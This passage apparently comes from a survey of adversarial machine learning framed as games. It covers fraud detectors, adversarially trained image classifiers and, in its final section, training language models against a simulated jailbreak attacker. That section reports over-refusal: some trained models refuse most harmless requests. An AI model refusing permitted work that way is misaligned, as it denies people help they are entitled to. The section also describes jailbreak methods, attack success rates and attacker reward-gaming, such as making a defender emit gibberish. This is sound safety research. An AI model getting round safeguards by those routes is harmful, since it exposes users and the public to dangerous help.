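Kireev and colleagues then trained TabNet, a neural network for tables, against attackers with a fixed budget and against attackers whose budget depended on the gain. Each defence worked when the attacker behaved as assumed. Attackers did well against a model trained with a fixed budget only if they spent more than that budget. They succeeded against a model trained on card payments with a margin τ only if they would accept a profit smaller than τ. On home loans, training with a margin of $1 million reduced the attackers' success rate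 by 40% without affecting accuracy.

The margin also determines which payments the detector protects. A margin of $200 leaves payments below $200 unprotected and protects those above $220.30 against all three changes. The detector can still use the card type to judge small payments, so it loses less accuracy than if it had to protect every payment.

The two defences differed more when the attacker didn't behave as assumed.

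| Training | Attacker with a fixed budget | Attacker who seeks a profit |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget | Effective up to the assumed budget | Helped on card payments; little help on home loans |
| Budget set by the gain | More robust than the ordinary model | Effective on both |

On card payments, training with a fixed budget of $30 reduced accuracy so much that the bank would have done better to ignore the features an attacker could alter. On home loans, training with a fixed budget of $4,000 raised the profit of an attacker who chose targets by value. For any given accuracy, profit-seeking attackers made less profit when the model was trained with gain-dependent budgets than when it was trained with a fixed budget. Against attackers with a fixed budget, neither kind of training was consistently better. Kireev and colleagues therefore recommend gain-dependent budgets for a defender who doesn't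 know what the attacker wants.

These results may not carry over to a real bank. Guessing was right 50% of the time on card payments, which suggests that the test data held about as many frauds as honest payments. In practice, frauds are a tiny minority, and a detector with 75% accuracy on honest payments would block a quarter of the honest payments. The training method also requires a model whose loss changes smoothly with its inputs, which excludes decision trees. *FraudBench* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on fraud and credit-risk detectors, treats severe class imbalance and the use of tree models as requirements for a realistic test. In Kireev and colleagues' experiments, an undefended tree model was right about 83% of the time on card payments, compared with 77% for TabNet, so a bank that switched from the tree model to TabNet to use the defence would lose about six percentage points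 of accuracy before any effect of the defence itself.

### When the defender has the costs wrong

A bank can't look into a fraudster's accounts, but Kireev and colleagues argue that it needs only a lower bound on the attacker's costs. A detector that withstands everyone who can buy a new card for $20 also withstands people who have to pay $40. By the same reasoning, the bank needs an upper bound on the attacker's gain, because if it underestimates the gain, it sets the attacker's budget too low. For payments and loans, the amount is a natural starting point for estimating the gain.

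This caution reduces accuracy. In the extreme case, a bank that treats every change as free has to ignore all the alterable features, which lowers accuracy by 7 points on card payments and 12.4 on home loans. The effect of an error in the costs also depends on the size of the payment. If a new card costs $5 instead of the higher price the detector was built for, an attack on a $15 payment becomes profitable and the detector doesn't account for it. For a $2,000 payment, a fraudster who only wants to break even can afford the new card at either price, so the error makes no difference.

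In the intrusion game, underestimating a reward lowers the operator's payoff more than overestimating it by the same amount. Suppose the operator in the example believes that copying many records is worth 9 to the intruder when it is worth 11. It flags this attack 70% of the time instead of the correct 90%, so the intruder always copies many records and earns 4. The operator's payoff is −6.6, which is 1.6 lower than the −5 it would get if it knew the true reward. If the true reward is 7 instead, the operator flags the attack too often, and the extra false alarms lower its payoff by only 0.4, from −4.2 to −4.6. This agrees with the advice to err towards low costs and high gains for the attacker, at least where false alarms are not too harmful.

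The tests by Kireev and colleagues cover some of these mistakes. A defender who trained for an attacker with a budget of $10 did very badly against one with $1,000. In another test, fraudsters could raise the amount of a payment at a cost of $1 for each extra dollar, although the training had treated the gain as fixed. Training with gain-dependent budgets still made the detector more robust than an undefended one, but a smaller margin no longer reliably meant better protection. Kireev and colleagues did not test the effect of wrong prices for individual changes. They name the dependence on assumed costs and gains as the main limitation of their work.

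Their prices of $20 for a card and $10 for a SIM card come from online black markets at the time, while the $1,000 for a forged diploma and the $10,000 for a credit-score deal are only illustrations. None of these prices includes the fraudster's time or the risk of arrest, though Kireev and colleagues suggest reducing the gain by the expected loss from detection. The gains are even rougher estimates, because counting a whole home loan as profit assumes that the borrower never repays anything. On that assumption, the average profit was $400,000 to $600,000 per successful attack on undefended models.

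*FraudBench* tests whether an attacker who can change only certain features, and only to valid values, can get past the detector. This test needs less information about the attacker, since a bank can often establish which entries a customer controls without knowing what a criminal would pay to alter them. But a rule about which changes are possible treats every permitted change as costless and every other change as impossible. It can't distinguish a $15 payment from a $2,000 one if both would need the same new card.

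## Image classifiers trained against the worst small change

Research on attacks against image classifiers usually assumes that the adversary can make changes up to a fixed size at no cost and cannot make larger ones. The adversary tries to make the learner's loss as large as possible, so the game is zero-sum.

A neural network that correctly recognises the object in a photograph may fail when the photograph's pixels change too slightly for people to notice. This research grew out of that weakness. The usual defence is adversarial training, which trains the network on pictures altered to make it fail.

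### The objective and the training loop

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training its standard form. Let θ be the weights of the network, x a picture with true label y, and δ a change to its pixels. The learner looks for the θ that minimises the average, over all pictures, of

max L(θ, x + δ, y), where the maximum is over all changes δ in a set S.

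L is usually the log loss, −ln p, where p is the network's probability for the true label. S contains every change that alters no pixel value by more than ε. On CIFAR-10, the collection of small photographs that Ehrenberg and colleagues used, ε is usually 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, written 8/255.

The manipulation cost is zero inside S and infinite outside it, so altering every pixel by 8 has the same zero cost as altering one. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels in three colours). Suppose these numbers are scaled to run from 0 to 1, and a classifier's score is their weighted sum, with a weight of 0.01 on each. Shifting one number by 8/255 moves the score by about 0.0003, but shifting all of them by that amount in the harmful direction moves it by about 0.96.

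Nobody has a formula for the small change to an image that most increases a neural network's loss, so Mądry and colleagues search for it with *projected gradient descent*.

1. Start from a random change within the limit.
2. Calculate how the loss depends on each pixel value, and move every value a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
3. If a value is now more than ε from the original, move it back to the limit.
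4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues took seven steps of size 2.
5. Adjust the network's weights to lower the loss on the altered picture, and go on to the next one.

Step 5 treats the altered picture as fixed, although a different network would face a different worst change. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth losses, because the slope of the worst-case loss equals the slope of the ordinary loss at the worst change. Neural networks don't quite meet the theorem's conditions, and the search finds only an approximately worst change, but the worst-case loss still fell steadily in the experiments.

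The quality of the defence depends on how well the search finds the worst change. Networks that Mądry and colleagues trained against a single large step learned to resist that attack but not one that took repeated steps. To test the repeated search, they started it from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures. The searches ended at different altered pictures with very similar losses, so they conjecture that other gradient-based methods won't find changes with much higher losses.

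The CIFAR-10 network trained against attacks was right 87.3% of the time on unaltered pictures and 45.8% of the time under attack. An ordinary network of the same design scored 95.2% on unaltered pictures. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the attack could change each pixel by up to 30% of the range from black to white. The network trained against it scored 98.8% without an attack and 89.3% with one. That attack searched for the worst change with 100 steps from each of 20 starting points. A weaker search, with 40 steps from one starting point, would have put the accuracy under attack at 93.2%. Because a search can miss the worst change, each accuracy measured under attack is an upper limit on the accuracy against that change.

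Mądry and colleagues point out that if the worst-case loss is small, "no allowed attack will fool the network". This minimax guarantee holds whatever the adversary wants.

### Best responses that never settle

During training, the adversary responds to the current network and the learner responds to the current attack, much as players take turns in a game. In the spam game of Dalvi and colleagues, taking turns led to a cycle. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) proved that such a cycle can also occur in a zero-sum game, even with a linear classifier.

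Balcan and colleagues study a game in which the label y is +1 or −1 and feature i has an average value of yμᵢ. The features are independent given the label. The learner picks weights w to minimise the average hinge loss plus a penalty (λ/2)‖w‖², and the adversary may shift each feature by up to ε to maximise the same sum. The adversary's best response is to shift each feature by ε in the direction that lowers the true label's score. If |μᵢ| ≤ ε, this shift can move the feature's average to zero or past it, and they call the feature *non-robust*.

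Take a feature with μ = 0.01 and let ε = 0.02. The table follows its average for examples with label +1.

| Round | Learner's current weight | Adversary's shift | Average after the shift | Learner's next weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | positive | −0.02 | −0.01 | negative |
| 2 | negative | +0.02 | +0.03 | positive |
| 3 | positive | −0.02 | −0.01 | negative |

Balcan and colleagues prove that a non-zero weight on such a feature can't keep its sign from one round to the next. With enough of these features and enough regularisation, the classifier keeps relying on them and its weights never converge.

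The game has an equilibrium in which the adversary shifts the feature by only 0.01, making the feature's average zero for both labels. The learner then has no reason to use the feature and gives it a weight of zero. The adversary has no reason to shift it further, because changes to an ignored feature don't affect the loss. The same holds for every non-robust feature, so the equilibrium classifier relies only on features that the adversary can't push past zero.

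All equilibria have the same classifier, and the proof takes one line. Let U(a, w) be the learner's cost when the attack is a and the weights are w, and let (a, u) and (b, v) be two equilibria. Since neither player can gain by changing alone,

U(b, u) ≤ U(a, u) ≤ U(a, v) ≤ U(b, v) ≤ U(b, u).

All the terms are therefore equal, so u and v are both best responses to the attack a. The penalty on large weights gives the learner only one best response, so u = v. The argument works only if the players' costs are exact opposites, so it fails for the spam senders of Brückner and colleagues, who share the provider's interest in legitimate mail.

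A learner can reach the equilibrium classifier by committing first. It puts the formula for the adversary's response into its own loss and minimises the average of

max(0, 1 − y w · x + ε Σ |wᵢ|) + (λ/2)‖w‖².

In the example, a unit of weight on the feature adds 0.01 to the average of y w · x but 0.02 to the term with ε, so the learner does better putting no weight on the feature.

Balcan and colleagues compared the two methods on artificial data with 2,000 weak features like this one and one robust feature that was right 70% of the time. When the learner and adversary took turns, the resulting classifier was right on every unaltered example and wrong on every attacked one. When the learner committed first, its classifier was right 70% of the time, with or without an attack. Robustness here lowers accuracy on unaltered examples by 30 points, because the weak features together identify the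 label perfectly.

The theorem assumes that each player optimises fully on every turn, whereas Mądry and colleagues' learner takes one small step and then faces a new attack. When Balcan and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell the digits 0 and 1 apart, the two methods were about equally robust if the learner took one step per turn. With two steps, the robust accuracy of the turn-taking method dropped by about 10%, and with three by almost 20%.

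Danskin's theorem explains this result, which they call surprising. Where the loss is positive, its slope in wᵢ on an attacked example is −yxᵢ + ε sign(wᵢ), which is also the slope of the formula above, so both methods take the same first step. From the second step on, the turn-taking learner is adjusting to an attack on its earlier weights. The result is a good reason not to fit each batch of attacks too closely, but it doesn't show that the usual training loop fails.

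### An adversary that maximises the wrong quantity

The learner in this game tries to reduce classification errors and the adversary tries to cause them, but in practice both optimize the log loss instead. Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023) argue in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* that this substitution is safe for the learner but a mistake for the adversary.

When the learner's network picks a wrong label, it gives the true label a probability of at most one half, so the log loss on that image is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. The error rate is therefore at most the average log loss divided by ln 2. If the average is 0.069, at most 10% of the answers are wrong.

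The same inequality doesn't guarantee the adversary success, because a high log loss doesn't mean the classifier's answer is wrong. Suppose the adversary can choose between two changes to a picture with three possible labels.

| Change | True label | Second label | Third label | Log loss | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.92 | correct |
| B | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.80 | wrong |

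Suppose that one small change to a picture, A, gives a higher log loss than another, B, but only B makes the network misclassify the picture. An adversary that maximises the log loss chooses A and causes no error. If this happens in training, the network never learns to resist B. If it happens in a test, the tester counts the picture as safe even though B would cause an error.

The possible mismatch grows with the number of labels. With K labels, a network can answer correctly while giving the true label a probability only just above 1/K, so the log loss of a correct answer can be almost ln K, which is 2.3 for ten labels and 6.9 for a thousand. The problem disappears with two labels, because lowering the true label's probability always brings the network closer to an error. Spam filters and the linear game of Balcan and colleagues are therefore unaffected.

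Robey and colleagues give the adversary a different objective. For each wrong label j, the *margin* is the network's score for j minus its score for the true label. The network errs when any margin is positive, so the adversary should choose the change that maximizes the largest margin. If that margin isn't positive, no allowed change causes an error. In the example, the margin is the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. The largest margin is ln(0.30/0.40) = −0.29 for change A and ln(0.50/0.45) = 0.11 for change B, so this adversary chooses B.

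The result is a problem with two levels. The learner minimises the log loss on the altered pictures, and the adversary alters each picture to maximise the largest margin. To solve the adversary's problem, Robey and colleagues run a separate gradient search for each wrong label and keep the change with the largest margin. They call this the best targeted attack, or BETA. It takes nine searches per picture on CIFAR-10 and would take 999 with a thousand labels.

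Their title slightly misdescribes the players, because the game is still zero-sum when measured in errors, as they acknowledge. The two cost functions differ only because the number of errors has no useful slope, so each player needs a smooth substitute, and the learner's substitute doesn't suit the adversary. By contrast, the spam senders modelled by Brückner and colleagues had a different cost function because they wanted something different.

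Robey and colleagues trained the same type of network on CIFAR-10 with several methods and attacked each network in five ways. They tested each network at the end of training and at its best point during training, which they chose using separate pictures. The table gives the lowest accuracy under any of the five attacks. TRADES and MART are variants of adversarial training.

| Training method | Unaltered pictures, best point | Under attack, best point | Under attack, end of training |
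|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues' loop, 10 steps | 83.7% | 43.6% | 39.5% |
| TRADES | 81.6% | 43.3% | 41.0% |
| MART | 78.8% | 44.8% | 41.1% |
| BETA, 10 steps | 85.4% | 44.3% | 44.1% |
| BETA, 20 steps | 82.1% | 45.3% | 45.3% |

The main difference is in the last column. With the older methods, accuracy under attack on new pictures peaks and then falls during training, a problem known as *robust overfitting*. With BETA it hardly falls. Robey and colleagues conclude that robust overfitting comes from giving the adversary the wrong objective. The results fit this explanation, but they come from one network design and one collection of pictures. A developer who already stops training near the peak would gain little from BETA.

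The mismatch also seems fairly small in tests on CIFAR-10. At its best point, the network from Mądry and colleagues' loop had 45.9% accuracy under a 40-step attack on the log loss and 43.6% under ten steps of BETA. Mądry and colleagues had also tried an attack based on margins, which did slightly less damage to their network than the attack on the log loss.

Standard tests had already stopped relying on the log loss alone. Most researchers now measure robustness with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks described in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026). One of them maximises the log loss, and another maximises a ratio of differences between scores, which is close to a margin. On nine leading networks, BETA's estimate of robust accuracy was within 0.17 percentage points of AutoAttack's and took far less computation. The score-difference attack alone did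 just as well as BETA with the same number of steps. Robey and colleagues therefore mainly contribute an explanation of why such attacks work, and a reason to use them in training too.

### How robust classifiers are now

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust classifiers with ordinary ones. The robust classifiers came from RobustBench, a public ranking based on AutoAttack. The table shows the most robust classifier for each of three image collections. CIFAR-100 has 100 labels and ImageNet has 1,000.

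| Collection and limit | Best ordinary classifier, no attack | Most robust classifier, no attack | Most robust classifier, under attack | Break-even share of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 99.5% | 93.6% | 75.3% | 7% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 96.1% | 75.1% | 44.8% | 32% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 91.0% | 78.8% | 62.1% | 16% |

The last column gives the share of pictures that attackers would have to alter for the robust classifier to make fewer errors overall than the ordinary one. This share is calculated assuming that the ordinary classifier gets every altered picture wrong and that all errors are equally bad. If the ordinary classifier got some altered pictures right, the share would be higher.

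Accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 has risen by almost 30 points since Mądry and colleagues' network. The top three classifiers in the ranking all use *MeanSparse* (2024), which modifies a network after adversarial training. Bunzel notes that the newest classifier in the ranking dates from 2024. The basic training method hasn't changed much either. The robust ImageNet classifiers in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) were trained with the same loop, using three search steps per picture.

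Robust classifiers are less accurate than ordinary ones on unaltered pictures, partly because their designs differ. When Bunzel compared each robust classifier with an ordinary one of the same or a similar design, the robust classifiers were less accurate by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 17.5 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet.

These figures apply only at the stated limits. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that a smaller network, adversarially trained on CIFAR-100 with a ten-step search, had an accuracy under attack of 23.8% at a limit of 8/255, 10.9% at 16/255 and 4.1% at 32/255.

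Perfect accuracy under attack may be impossible. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) examined the 2,629 CIFAR-10 test pictures that a leading network got wrong under AutoAttack. The researchers showed the altered pictures to people and to the language model GPT-4, and used the responses to class 727 of them as invalid, meaning that the original label was no longer a fair standard for the network. People's average accuracy was about 90%, close to the ceiling the researchers predicted for ever larger networks and better training data.

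### Whether real attackers face such a limit

A classifier with high accuracy under these attacks would be secure only if attackers kept to the limit on the size of the change. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) sorted attackers by what an altered input has to preserve. They looked for real attackers who would have to keep to the limit and found none.

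| What the attacker must preserve | Example |
|---|---|
| The exact appearance of a given picture | None that they found convincing |
| The content of a given picture | Streaming a boxing match illegally without detection |
| An innocent appearance | Getting past a face-recognition camera while guards watch |
| A message or a function | Spam, malicious software |
| Nothing | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

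Viewers of an illegal stream don't mind if the sender has cropped the picture or added a border. A person banned from a building can choose any disguise that looks like a real face. Neither attacker gains anything by keeping each pixel within 8/255 of some original.

The best-known example in this research is a stop sign with subtle markings that make a self-driving car misread it. Gilmer and colleagues reply that an attacker could put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which works in any light and takes no knowledge of machine learning. Their objection is about manipulation costs. The standard game assigns no cost to a calculated pattern and doesn't allow the adversary to knock the sign down, although a real attacker would find that much easier.

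An attacker may also be able to choose the picture. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unaltered pictures until the classifier gets one wrong. Robust classifiers are more vulnerable to this because they make more errors on unaltered pictures. With ten random CIFAR-10 pictures, the attacker would succeed about 48% of the time against the most robust classifier in Bunzel's comparison, and about 5% of the time against the best ordinary one.

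Gilmer and colleagues also tested Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network against larger changes that left the digit readable. When they altered only the background, the network's accuracy fell to zero. Drawing a line across the picture at random also caused misclassifications. Half of these attacks needed six attempts or fewer, and the attacker didn't need to know anything about the network.

Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper, disagrees with part of its argument in a separate subsection. His co-authors suggest that a classifier that errs on more of the possible inputs is easier to attack. Goodfellow answers that the number of such inputs is mostly irrelevant to security, and that it matters more whether errors are easy to find and repeat. A simple procedure can produce an error near almost any picture, even if such errors make up a negligible share of all possible pictures. He considers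 it unrealistic to assume that attackers are always present or never present, and recommends weighting the two kinds of accuracy by how often attacks are likely to occur. The break-even shares above are a rough version of that calculation.

The worst-case guarantee holds whatever the attacker's motives, which helps a learner who knows what attackers can do but not what they want. But Gilmer and colleagues' main objection is that attackers aren't limited to the changes in S. They can also crop a picture, choose another one or knock over a sign, and the guarantee doesn't cover these moves.

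Even for changes inside S, the guarantee is usually weaker in practice than in theory. It requires finding the worst change, which is NP-hard in general, so researchers rely on attacks they can compute. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 published defences that later attacks showed to be less robust than originally reported. AutoAttack has made measurements of robustness more reliable, but it still gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy.

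Raising ε enough to allow realistic changes such as small shifts would also allow changes that destroy a picture's content. Shifting a whole picture sideways by one pixel is barely noticeable, but it can change many pixel values by far more than 8/255. If every pixel value may change by half of its range, the adversary can turn any picture a uniform grey, and no classifier can recover the label.

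The objective of Mądry and colleagues works with any set S of allowed changes, so a modeller who knows what an attacker can afford can limit S to changes within that budget, as Kireev and colleagues did with card payments. This is harder for images because nobody has a list of prices for disguises, borders and fallen signs.

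## Language models trained against a simulated attacker

Developers train chat models to refuse requests for harmful help, such as instructions for making a weapon. Some users get around this by rewording the request, which is called a *jailbreak*. A jailbreak is another evasion attack, but nobody has a formula for the most damaging rewording of a sentence, so researchers train a second language model to look for rewordings and train the first to refuse the reworded requests.

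The attacker and the defender both learn by reinforcement learning. A model writes a text, a judge (usually a third language model) scores it, and training makes high-scoring texts more likely. The score is called a *reward*, which is a cost with the sign reversed. Researchers train the two models together so that neither specialises against an outdated version of the other.

### A game with opposed rewards

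*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses a single model for both roles. The method is called Self-RedTeam, and each training round has five steps.

1. The program draws a seed request from WildJailbreak, a public collection of harmful and harmless requests. Half of the 26,000 seeds are harmful.
2. The model, in the role of attacker, rewrites the seed to mislead the defender about whether it is harmful. Half of the seeds skip this step.
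3. The same model, in the role of defender, answers the request without seeing the seed or the attacker's private reasoning.
4. A judge model called WildGuard decides whether the request is harmful, whether the answer is harmful and whether the answer is a refusal.
5. Each role receives its reward, and training adjusts the model's weights.

The defender gains a fixed amount if its answer is harmless and loses that amount if it is harmful. It gains a second amount for refusing a harmful request or answering a harmless one, and loses that amount for answering a harmful request or refusing a harmless one. The attacker's payoff is the negative of the defender's. If both amounts are 1, the main outcomes are as follows.

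| Request | Answer | Defender's reward | Attacker's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | 2 | −2 |
| Harmful | Safe answer that isn't a refusal | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | −2 | 2 |
| Harmless | Helpful answer | 2 | −2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | 0 | 0 |

These two rewards always add up to zero, so a model trained on their sum would learn nothing. Liu and colleagues instead apply each reward only to the text the model wrote in the corresponding role, and rescale the rewards separately for each role.

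### How the attacker can score without causing harm

When the rewards are exact opposites, the attacker gains from anything that lowers the defender's score. In the table, it scores higher when the defender refuses a harmless request than when the defender answers it helpfully. Rewarding the attacker for these refusals is useful because a defender that faced only harmful requests could win by refusing everything. But an attacker could also score by changing what the seed asks for, which would upset the balance between harmful and harmless requests.

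Liu and colleagues therefore give the attacker an extra reward if the judge puts the rewritten request in the same class as the seed, and an equal penalty if not. Both roles also gain or lose a little depending on whether they keep their private reasoning separate from their answer. The opponent's reward doesn't offset these extra terms, so the full game is no longer zero-sum.

*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) uses similar opposed rewards but trains two separate models. Its only extra term rewards the attacker's output format, and the refusal term depends on whether the original seed was harmful. If the attacker turns a harmful seed into a harmless request and the defender answers it, the refusal term penalizes the defender for not refusing the seed, which it never saw. With both amounts again set to 1, the attacker gets 0 instead of the −2 it would get from a refusal. Training on such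 cases would teach the defender to refuse harmless requests.

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) argues that an attacker with opposed rewards can succeed by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good refusal. This makes the attacker's task too easy, the paper argues, and leaves the defender poorly prepared for real jailbreaks. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) defends exactly opposed rewards, arguing that they prevent degenerate solutions in which both roles' scores rise together. In its method, one judge rates each answer from 1 to 5, and the two roles receive complementary rewards based on the rating.

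### A game with separate rewards

Paulus and colleagues call their method AdvGame. They use separate models for the attacker and defender, arguing that a model able to write harmful attacks would be unsafe as a defender. The defender's objective is to comply with the request when the seed is harmless and to *deflect*, which means offering safe, related information, when it is harmful. The attacker's objective is to make the defender comply on harmful seeds and deflect on harmless ones.

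The next table shows how this differs from opposed rewards for a harmful seed. The scores are illustrative, on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Answer | Defender's score for deflection | Attacker's score if opposed | Attacker's score for compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flat refusal | 4 | −4 | 0 |
| Safe, related information | 9 | −9 | 0 |

When the scores are opposed, the attacker gains as much from gibberish as from a full answer, but when they are separate, it gains only from a full answer. Both players then benefit from a readable answer, much as the email provider and honest senders both benefit when legitimate mail arrives.

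A training round goes as follows.

1. The program draws 32 seeds, and the attacker rewrites each one twice.
2. A judge checks whether each rewritten request keeps the meaning of its seed. A faithful version always beats an unfaithful one, and if both are unfaithful, the program skips the seed.
3. The defender writes two answers to each faithful request, seeing only the request.
4. A judge compares the two answers and picks the one that better serves the defender's aim.
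5. If both requests are faithful, a judge compares their winning answers and picks the request whose answer better serves the attacker's aim.
6. Each model trains on its own pairs of winners and losers.

The judge compares texts side by side because language models are better at this than at giving consistent scores. Let g be the logarithm of the factor by which training has changed the winner's probability, minus the same quantity for the loser. The model minimises

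ln(1 + e^(−βg)), with β = 0.1.

This is the logistic loss applied to pairs of texts. If the model has doubled the winner's probability and halved the loser's, g is about 1.39 and the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.63. A smaller β also lets the model move further from its starting point, so β limits how strange the attacker's requests can become. This limit works a little like a manipulation cost, but it depends on how unlikely a text is, not on how hard it is to write.

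### What the equilibrium theorems assume

Liu and colleagues prove that at a Nash equilibrium of the zero-sum game, the defender gives a safe answer to every request. They assume that a harmful answer scores −1, a safe answer scores at least 0, and a refusal always counts as safe. If the equilibrium defender answered some request harmfully, the attacker could send that request every time, so the defender's equilibrium score could be no higher than −1. But the defender could score at least 0 by refusing everything, so it would not be playing a best response.

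The proof assumes that the defender gives one fixed answer to each request, but language models usually pick answers at random. Suppose the attacker always sends the hardest request and the defender refuses, which is the best possible answer and is worth 0. On another request, the defender would give a good answer worth 1 with probability 60% and a harmful answer worth −1 with probability 40%. The average is 0.2, so the attacker has no reason to switch to that request. The defender has no reason to improve its answer either, because the attacker never sends the request. These strategies are therefore a Nash equilibrium, even though the defender has a 40% chance of answering the second request harmfully.

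Wen and colleagues close this gap with a stricter equilibrium, in which the defender must respond optimally to every possible request, including those the attacker never sends. If every request has a safe reply that scores at least 0, an optimal defender never gives an answer that scores below 0. They say computing this equilibrium exactly is generally intractable for language models, so they approximate it by training each model in turn while holding the other fixed.

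Liu and colleagues' training procedure doesn't fully meet their theorem's conditions either. Its extra rewards fall outside the zero-sum game, though they argue that these act as penalties that keep both roles within the rules. More importantly, nothing guarantees that training reaches an equilibrium. The trained models still give many harmful answers, which the theorem would rule out if its conditions held.

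Paulus and colleagues show that their game has a unique equilibrium, but they don't claim that its defender is always safe. At the equilibrium, the probability of an answer is proportional to its starting probability times e^(R/β), where R is its reward. Suppose a model starts out giving a harmful answer 30% of the time and a safe one otherwise. The equilibrium probability of the harmful answer is about 0.002% if the judge prefers the safe answer in 73% of comparisons, but about 5.5% if the judge prefers the safe answer in only 55%.

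Their argument also assumes that the defender can choose the probability of every answer freely and knows the original seed, but a real defender sees only the request. If the same wording could come from a harmful or a harmless seed, the best answer depends on how often the attacker uses that wording for each kind of seed, and the argument no longer applies as it stands.

### Harmful answers and refusals of harmless requests

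Liu and colleagues trained small open models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. The table gives results for WildJailbreak's adversarial test requests, some harmful and some harmless but worded like jailbreaks. Each model's name includes its size in billions of parameters.

| Model | Harmful answers before training | Harmful answers after | Harmless requests refused before | Harmless requests refused after |
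|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.4% | 48.9% | 0.8% | 2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 74.2% | 37.2% | 0.8% | 3.1% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 67.5% | 21.4% | 1.6% | 6.4% |
| Llama 3.1-8B, safety training removed | 99.1% | 24.0% | 0.8% | 19.4% |

These models also trained on ordinary conversations to preserve the quality of their answers. Without those conversations, the 14B model gave harmful answers only 27.2% of the time, but its win rate against GPT-4o in a test of general helpfulness fell from 37% to 21%.

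The main baseline trained only the defender, on a fixed set of requests and the same ordinary conversations. With this training, 50.5% of the 14B model's answers were harmful, compared with 37.2% with self-play. For the 7B model, the rates were 56.6% and 48.9%. On HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests, the two 7B models were almost equal, at 15.9% and 16.1%. The benefit of training the attacker therefore varied with the model and the test.

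A model can have a low rate of harmful answers because it refuses too much. Llama 3.1-8B trained without private reasoning or ordinary conversations gave harmful answers to only 2.4% of the harmful WildJailbreak requests, but it refused 47.2% of the harmless ones. Another defence, LLM-LAT, reduced harmful answers on HarmBench to 2.3%, but the model refused 99.6% of the harmless requests in XSTest, which only sound dangerous.

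Paulus and colleagues compared their method with Self-RedTeam on two models. They used GPT-4o to judge harm, so their figures aren't directly comparable with those above. In the table, "scores" means that the judge rated single answers, and "comparisons" means the full method.

| Model and training | Harmful answers, WildJailbreak | Harmful answers, HarmBench | Harmless requests refused, WildJailbreak | Harmless requests refused, XSTest |
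|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 69.6% | 31.6% | 0.0% | 17.6% |
| Self-RedTeam | 41.1% | 16.8% | 1.6% | 17.2% |
| AdvGame with scores | 22.3% | 14.9% | 6.4% | 14.8% |
| AdvGame with comparisons | 8.5% | 4.7% | 5.6% | 18.8% |
| Llama 3.1-8B, original | 58.6% | 25.0% | 1.2% | 15.6% |
| Self-RedTeam | 11.5% | 14.9% | 27.2% | 24.4% |
| AdvGame with scores | 1.5% | 1.7% | 54.4% | 19.2% |
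| AdvGame with comparisons | 6.4% | 7.4% | 30.1% | 12.0% |

On Qwen, the full method greatly reduced harmful answers while adding few refusals. On Llama, it made the model refuse almost a third of the harmless WildJailbreak requests. Paulus and colleagues attribute these refusals to a weaker attacker, which wrote too few harmless requests that looked suspicious.

Separate rewards may explain only part of the improvement over Self-RedTeam. AdvGame with scores is the closest match to Self-RedTeam, although it uses two models. On Qwen, it lowered harmful answers on HarmBench only from 16.8% to 14.9%, while the full method reached 4.7%. The full method also generates its training texts from a running average of each model's weights. Without this averaging, harmful answers on HarmBench rose to 19.9%. Freezing the attacker raised them only to 5.1% on HarmBench but roughly doubled them on WildJailbreak,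 to 16.6%. None of these experiments changed only the attacker's reward from separate to opposed, so they can't show how much the gibberish problem matters in practice.

Another weakness of the Llama comparison is that its Self-RedTeam baseline may have trained less well than the original. Paulus and colleagues trained the baseline themselves with the public code, and it refused 27.2% of the harmless WildJailbreak requests. Liu and colleagues reported 6.4% for their own version, though the different judges may account for some of the gap.

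Fixed test requests also understate what an attacker can do by adapting to the model. PAIR, a program that revises its requests based on the model's answers, succeeded on 45.0% of HarmBench requests against the original Qwen2.5-7B, 37.2% against Self-RedTeam and 7.2% against AdvGame. In a separate test by Liu and colleagues, an attacker that spread its requests over several messages succeeded 88% of the time against the original 7B model and still 80% after self-play.

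### Whether real attackers want the same things

The trained defenders still give some harmful answers, so it matters which ones. In the games of Liu and Paulus and their colleagues, the attacker gets no more reward for an answer that would help a criminal steal a million dollars than for one of little use to anybody. It therefore has an incentive to look for the easiest failures, like a spam sender who counts only the filter's errors.

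PAIR's success rates roughly indicate how AdvGame affects attackers who want money. Suppose each run costs $1 and the attacker tries requests at random. A success then costs about $2.22 on average against the original Qwen model and $13.89 against AdvGame. Someone who makes $5 from each success would give up against AdvGame, but someone who makes $100 would continue. An attacker who needs one particular answer can't rely on this average, because the defender may always or never fail on that request.

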